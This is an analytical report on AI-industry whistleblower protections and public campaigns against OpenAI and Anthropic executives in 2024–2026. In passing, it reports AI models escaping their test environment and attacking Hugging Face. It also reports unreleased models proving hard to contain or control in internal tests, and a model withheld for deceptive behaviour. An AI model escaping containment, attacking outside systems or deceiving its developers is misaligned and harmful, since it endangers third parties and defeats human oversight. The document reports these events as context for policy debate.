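Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Few people would take that risk. Altman pointed out that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, but the threat of losing it could still keep former employees quiet.

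### What Altman said he knew

Altman apologised on X and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He wrote of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents his statement alongside Vox's findings.

Vox then published documents that executives had signed. On April 10, 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers that allowed the company handling OpenAI's equity to take equity back. Gizmodo reported that Diane Yoon, a former head of personnel, and Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, had also signed documents with such provisions. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that restricted what former staff could say.

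Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the terms, but it doesn't prove that he read them, since chief executives sign a lot of long documents from lawyers. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and no court has tested his claim. Altman was responsible for the terms whether or not he knew about them, as he himself accepted.

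On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed their exit agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The exceptions seem to have been people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

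Two months earlier, after the WilmerHale review, OpenAI had announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline gave current staff a new way to raise concerns internally, but former employees still risked their savings if they raised concerns outside the company.

### The right to warn and the complaint to the SEC

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that companies know far more than the public about the risks of their models and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. They asked AI companies to:

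- stop banning criticism about risks, and stop punishing it by withholding vested equity;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise such concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most controversial, because an employee who misjudges a risk could reveal secrets needlessly. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. Eleven signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

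In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to SEC rewards for tips and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. KKC, a law firm that represented anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, calls the agreements illegal in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over them.

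The whistleblowers could cite the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. An agreement that does so can break the rule even if it never silences anyone. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would not have helped Kokotajlo warn the public about AI.

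### What California protects

California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported lawbreaking, and SB 53 added to it in January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report a suspected breach of SB 53. For example, anyone on a large developer's staff can tell the attorney general if the company ignores its own safety framework or publishes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

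A smaller group can report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague in the same group who has the power to investigate. They can be mistaken about the danger as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it exists.

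Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell the board about reports every quarter. Such a channel might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, but it would not have covered most of the complaints about Altman's honesty, because it covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53.

LawAI finds it unclear who belongs to the smaller group. An engineer who guards a model's weights might belong, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident, but a court could limit the group to a few safety specialists. LawAI also points out that the law doesn't protect contractors, whom companies often hire to test models. An earlier version of the bill included them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, could not recall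 key details of the last-minute changes when the San Francisco Public Press asked him.

The bar for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, is also high. If a safety researcher had foreseen that OpenAI's models might escape their test environment and break into Hugging Face, the researcher might have had no protection for warning the state, because the likely damage was far below $1 billion. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover significant harm to one person.

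Even a protected warning may achieve little, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. An employee's lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, because the employee can win damages and legal fees, and the company may have to prove that it had another reason for its actions.

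Companies usually give another reason for dismissing an employee who has raised concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections were not the reason and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The risks to children that she raised, however serious, would probably not have met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

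### The federal bill

The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI employees needed their own law, according to LawAI. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

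| | SB 53 | Federal proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Apparently not passed |
| Who has protection | All employees for reports of lawbreaking; a smaller group for catastrophic risks | Employees, plus contractors in the defence bill version |
| Dangers they can report when no law is broken | Catastrophic risks only | Any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
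| Reports to the press or public | Not protected | Not protected |

The federal standard is much better suited to AI because an employee would not have to estimate whether a failure might kill more than 50 people. The bill would also stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers or forcing them to take retaliation claims to private arbitration.

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want three changes. They argue that it should punish companies for imposing a silencing agreement at all, because people obey agreements they don't know are unenforceable. It should also protect unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off. Finally, it should state that taking back equity, as OpenAI threatened to do, counts as retaliation, a question the current text leaves to the courts. Karl Koch, one of Sayidali's two co-authors, runs the AI Whistleblower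 Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI employees. In its suggested amendments, AIWI (2026) also asks Congress to protect people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent.

The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, alone or as part of another law. Its prospects in the next Congress look reasonable, since Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats. But many larger AI bills now compete for lawmakers' time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models.

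The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out that federal securities law can already protect AI staff who report that a listed company has misled investors about its technology. Anthropic listed in November, so an employee who thinks its prospectus misstates an important safety problem can now report it to the SEC. Listing also gives the company less control over its staff's wealth, because they can sell shares on the open market once any restrictions expire. OpenAI's staff still depend on private sales.

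### What employees achieved without much protection

Former OpenAI staff used their freedom to speak. Twelve of them filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. Later that month, others signed an open letter to California's attorney general opposing the restructuring, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control. The former employees were only one source of pressure, but they could describe from experience what the company had told its staff about its mission.

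A resignation can also get lawmakers' attention. In September 2026, sources told the news site Semafor that three senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because a researcher had quit Anthropic over fears that AI would get out of control, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. None of the three proposals Hashim and colleagues counted in December came from those senators, so the resignation has not yet produced a law.

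Employees have the most power when they act together, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 to bring Altman back. Anthropic's employees now also have a limited vote through their own class of shares. Staff won't necessarily use either kind of power for safety.

### The warnings of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios published the broadest account so far of what AI employees fear, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

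Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees who knew what release would involve feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several said their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to do more security work. Anthropic's first point is right and counts against the idea of internal-only models, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

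Mills's report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies. Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented it, and neither company denied it in the responses she quoted. People have also said similar things under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead, for example, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that month because of its deceptive behaviour.

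The report cannot show how common the fears are. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, two dozen people would be about a quarter of 1% of the staff, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Worried people also have more reason to call a reporter than others do. The 2023 letter demanding Altman's return was much better evidence of how many people shared a view, because more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed it.

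Readers also cannot judge how dangerous the models are without the test results. The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell who ran a test and who only heard about it, or what motives the sources had. Employees who want to stop training are more believable because they are arguing against their own financial interest. But describing a model as almost too powerful to control can also impress investors, and Anthropic had listed its shares that same month.

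The fear that executives will choose profit is a prediction, and the record so far is mixed. OpenAI gave up a flagship release, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Employees may know of decisions that would show whether the fear is justified, but the details needed to check their accounts could also identify them.

The outside auditors whom both companies have agreed to hire could survey all technical staff in confidence and publish the totals. This would show whether "many" means 5% or 60%, though not whether the worried employees are right. Congress could go further by subpoenaing employees, and Senator Ed Markey jokingly suggested on election night that Democrats would issue a lot of subpoenas. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse anyone from a congressional subpoena, and a witness under oath has to answer follow-up questions that an anonymous source can avoid.

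## Public campaigns against AI executives and what they changed

People outside an AI company can rarely sue its leaders or vote them out, but they can criticise them in public and hope that someone with more power responds. In 2026 the New Yorker investigated Altman's honesty, activists and OpenAI's own staff objected to Brockman's political donations, and a coalition of scientists and technologists called Anthropic unsafe just before its stock market listing. A year earlier, OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised it. Only Brockman clearly changed his behaviour, and his colleagues probably influenced him more than the public did.

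### The New Yorker's investigation of Altman

In early April 2026, a few weeks before Musk's lawsuit went to trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word article on whether Altman had misled colleagues and directors too often to be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI. They said they had spoken to more than 100 people familiar with him, according to AI Directory. Former insiders and board-level figures described him as deceptive, and some thought him too untrustworthy to oversee what OpenAI was founded to build (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*).

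The reporters also used memos by OpenAI staff, which they called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026)). Ilya Sutskever, who sent the outside directors his 52-page memo in 2023, wrote some of them, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote others. Both men now run rival companies, but they had no competing business to promote when they compiled the memos at OpenAI.

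The number of interviewees who saw a deception themselves matters more than the total of a hundred. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Mira Murati had told him, and people who repeat the same colleague's story are not independent witnesses. The agreement between Sutskever and Amodei is stronger evidence, because Amodei left OpenAI long before the events of 2023 and must have been describing earlier ones.

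Altman replied in a blog post, and defended himself under oath at Musk's trial in May.

Altman kept his job and all his formal powers after the article appeared. Three weeks later, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that there was "little chance of another dramatic termination", partly because the new directors were pressing OpenAI harder for investor returns. In May, members of Congress and ten state attorneys general demanded information about Altman, mainly about his investments, which the Wall Street Journal and Musk's lawyers had done most to expose. The attorneys general also asked about his candour with the old board, and the article or the trial testimony may have encouraged them to.

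In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus treated the findings as a reason for outside review of Altman's decisions. He asked whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack. Under the formal rules, Altman can't make that decision alone because the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, but a chief executive could weaken that control by withholding information.

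Attackers also targeted Altman's home that spring. Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an interview recorded before the full extent of the attacks was clear, includes its host's condemnation of them. The attacks are a reason for critics to be exact in their accusations against a powerful executive, but not a reason to avoid investigating him.

### Brockman's donations to Leading the Future

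A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Fortune (2025) reported that a super PAC called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with plans to put $100 million behind politicians friendly to the AI industry and to oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The super PAC said Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

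Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. Its election filing for 2025 listed $12.5 million from each of them, according to NOTUS, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives the same totals up to March 31, 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that the second $25 million did not arrive in the following quarter either. The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, which brought their donations to the two super PACs to $50 million. Brockman's largest political donation before that was $5,400, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

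Critics inside OpenAI saw the money as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. The super PAC, Leading the Future, had campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules, including the New York assembly member Alex Bores, who lost a congressional primary. The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, brought together more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse the super PAC's money.

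QuitGPT overstated OpenAI's part in the super PAC Leading the Future. QuitGPT's website, *Bleeding the Future*, claims that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, but the donors it names are individuals, including Brockman and a co-founder of the software company Palantir. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, does not direct Leading the Future and cannot see into its operations. Brockman likewise said that he gave in a personal capacity and did not agree with all of the group's spending.

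The donation was still hard to separate from the company. Brockman is OpenAI's president, nearly all his known wealth is in OpenAI shares, and he had linked his political giving to OpenAI's mission. No formal check applied to the donation, because shareholders and regulators have no say over how an executive legally spends his own money on politics.

The New York Times reported Brockman's withdrawal on September 30, but he had made the decision by June. That timing rules out some of the explanations people have offered.

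| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Leading the Future says the second $25 million will arrive by the end of March |
| May | OpenAI employees question Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with the group |
| June 1 | OpenAI publishes its statement distancing itself from the group |
| About June 11 | Brockman tells staff that he has no plans to give more |
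| July | A group of employees say they will give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance; OpenAI admits that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| September | About 100 Democratic campaign workers urge their party to reject the group's money |
| September 30 | The New York Times reports Brockman's message |

The employees' donations, the Hugging Face attack and the campaign workers' letter all came too late to affect the June decision. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the donations and the letter as part of the backlash against the super PAC. All three events may have given Brockman reasons not to change his mind again.

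The best evidence for why OpenAI's president backed down is his own Slack message, in which he wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Lovely (2026) also credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory.

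Other things besides staff pressure may have contributed. The payment was already late before the May meeting, so Brockman may have been having doubts for months. He had also just spent part of May in court answering questions about his fortune. And Leading the Future hardly needed the money, since it held $51 million at the end of March, which would have made the donation easier to give up if he wanted peace with his staff. Staff pressure probably made him decide against a payment he had been delaying, or at least made him announce that decision.

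Even then, Brockman wrote only that he had no plans to give more "at this time". The $25 million he did not give equaled about a third of what the super PAC had raised by the end of March. The PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after passing $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). His withdrawal therefore did little to protect candidates such as Bores.

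OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements. The attack on Hugging Face, which had made AI safety a much bigger political issue over the summer, is a likelier cause of this change than the campaign.

### The statement that Anthropic is unsafe

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the launch came a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement is three sentences long, and its argument has five premises, some much better supported by evidence than others.

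Anthropic warns that AI which improves itself could concentrate power and escape human control. This is plainly true, and Anthropic would agree.

Anthropic is nevertheless racing to build self-improving AI first. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement accompanying the statement, criticises the gap between this effort and the company's safety branding. It also says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, which fits Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The effort and the branding are not contradictory, because someone who believes that other companies will build this technology anyway can sincerely think the world is safer if a careful company builds it first. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, objects to this belief, and described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the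 greater good". In his view, Anthropic's sincerity is not reassuring, because it removes a reason to stop.

One premise is that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. This is surely true, but a company may profit from a reputation it deserves. The premise adds to the argument only if the reputation is false, so it depends on the other two premises.

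One criticism of Anthropic is that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". In February it did drop its commitment to pause, but "quietly" is harder to defend because SB 53 requires large developers to publish such changes.

The last premise is that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation". In October the press obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had supported for months into legislative language, and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill shows what its backers are asking for. He later judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden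 so much state law. However, Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that campaigns for more regulation. A company that only wanted weak rules would be unlikely to do that, though it might if it expected the rules to hurt its competitors more.

Even if all five premises are true, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "safe" means. Anthropic could have broken promises and still be more careful than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. The signatories do not claim that Anthropic is worse than OpenAI or xAI. They accuse all of these companies of racing, and single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. The statement is therefore a much better argument against trusting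 Anthropic's branding than against choosing its products over a competitor's.

The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Oliver Hart, one of the economists who developed the idea of "amoral drift", also signed, as did Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The signatories' range of views suggests that no single faction wrote the text. But few of them are experts on how Anthropic tests its models, and Elmore and Verdon are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do next.

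This may be why the statement gives Anthropic no specific demand to meet. The signatories wrote that readers "must reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they did not ask the company to restore its pause commitment, publish its trust agreement or postpone the listing.

Anthropic had already answered some of the charges in its prospectus, where it defends the founders' control by arguing that they are especially suited to protect the mission. Cimino also pointed to an essay by Amodei on slowing frontier AI development, and said Anthropic was still working out whether the essay's ideas could become law. Neither answer addresses the critics' best-supported complaint, which is about the February decision.

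The listing went ahead and raised about $81 billion. Investors had almost no time to consider the statement before trading began, so the sale is a poor test of whether the statement persuaded anyone. Any effect is more likely to be on Anthropic's hiring, because people who choose the company for its mission have the most reason to care whether the criticism is right.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

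In August 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI served subpoenas on several small nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and people who are not part of a lawsuit can receive one.

Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, which was then before the legislature. OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On August 19, another process server knocked at the door of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

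Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests in the Encode subpoena, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, a post very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces them. Most were about links to Musk or his companies, to Meta and Zuckerberg, or to Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI. Three had no such limit. In these, OpenAI asked for:

- the name of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates;
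- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind the groups, because it found it odd for a safety organisation to side with Musk. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). Kwon said subpoenas were routine for anyone who joins a lawsuit, and that lawyers first ask for "all" documents and then negotiate.

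Kwon's explanation partly justifies the requests, since Musk was suing OpenAI while running a rival, and a court would want to know if he was paying for supporting briefs. But OpenAI could have learned that from the requests about Musk alone, and Calvin says Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. The request about SB 53 is especially hard to explain, because what Encode told legislators about whistleblowers had no bearing on whether Altman had broken a promise to Musk. Kwon's explanation fits Johnston's case even less well, because neither Johnston nor the Midas Project had taken part in the lawsuit. According to The Decoder, OpenAI still asked for his communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees.

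OpenAI got little from its requests for evidence. Encode's lawyers objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin says they never received a reply. Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered when the period for gathering evidence closed. Calvin also says a magistrate judge criticised OpenAI's wider conduct in seeking evidence. At the end of August, a magistrate judge stopped OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more material on Musk's $97.4 billion bid and Meta's possible part in it (Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

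The critics still suffered harm, which a company can cause without intending to and without winning anything in court. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his working life. He told the San Francisco Standard about the subpoena while SB 53 was pending, but waited until the governor had signed the bill to tell the full story, including the request for his communications about it. According to Futurism, Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after news coverage of the case.

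The groups continued to speak out. Calvin's account of a deputy coming to his door drew wide attention, and Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in the company's policy work while praising some of its safety research. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. These examples cover only groups that carried on, however, and there is no way to count the people who decided not to start a campaign after reading about Calvin's experience.

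### When pressure changes a decision

The campaigns that worked made narrow demands. Brockman could satisfy his colleagues by not giving money. OpenAI could end the scandal over its exit agreements in May 2024 by promising not to take back equity, and it could calm the #Keep4o protesters in August 2025 by restoring a model. In each case the company needed the unhappy staff or paying customers, and making the concession would harm it less than losing them.

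The New Yorker's reporters and the statement's signatories asked for much more. Altman could not fix a reputation for dishonesty with an announcement, and Anthropic could not stop trying to build self-improving AI without abandoning its business plan. OpenAI's directors could have acted on the article, but they had backed Altman after the WilmerHale review and knew that most of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 had lost their seats.

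A handful of episodes cannot establish a rule, and a damaged reputation can matter later. The reporting on Altman could influence how investors read OpenAI's prospectus or whom a future board believes in a dispute. But any such effect would be very hard to separate from the effects of the trial, the lawsuits over ChatGPT and the public's declining opinion of AI.

### Rivals, politics and the lack of another route

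Executives often answer such campaigns by pointing out who benefits from them, and they have some grounds. Musk's lawyers drew out much of the damaging testimony about Altman, and Amodei runs OpenAI's closest competitor. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, signed the statement against Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million to one side of a political fight in which Brockman had funded the other.

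A person's motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but not to dismiss it. Election filings show the Brockmans' donations, regardless of who complained about them, and Anthropic's dropped commitment is also documented. Motive matters more for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as what Altman said in a private meeting.

When critics are suspected of working for a rival, it also helps to check whether they target only one company. Johnston said that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", and a year later Johnston signed the statement against Anthropic, so it is hard to say which rival, if any, is directing him. Advocacy groups could make such suspicions easier to settle by naming their large donors, as Leading the Future has to. Some donors would have good reasons to stay anonymous, particularly if they work in the industry, but it was reasonable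 for OpenAI to ask about funding, even though it went about it in an unreasonable way.

Critics reply that they have nowhere else to take their objections. This is largely right about Brockman's donations, which no board or regulator was going to stop, and about Anthropic, whose mission the public cannot enforce. It is less true of OpenAI's restructuring, where campaigners went to two attorneys general with legal power over the charity and helped to win conditions that OpenAI must now obey. That is more than campaigners won from Altman or Anthropic through publicity alone. Several of those who campaigned over the restructuring received subpoenas from OpenAI while the attorneys general were still deciding.
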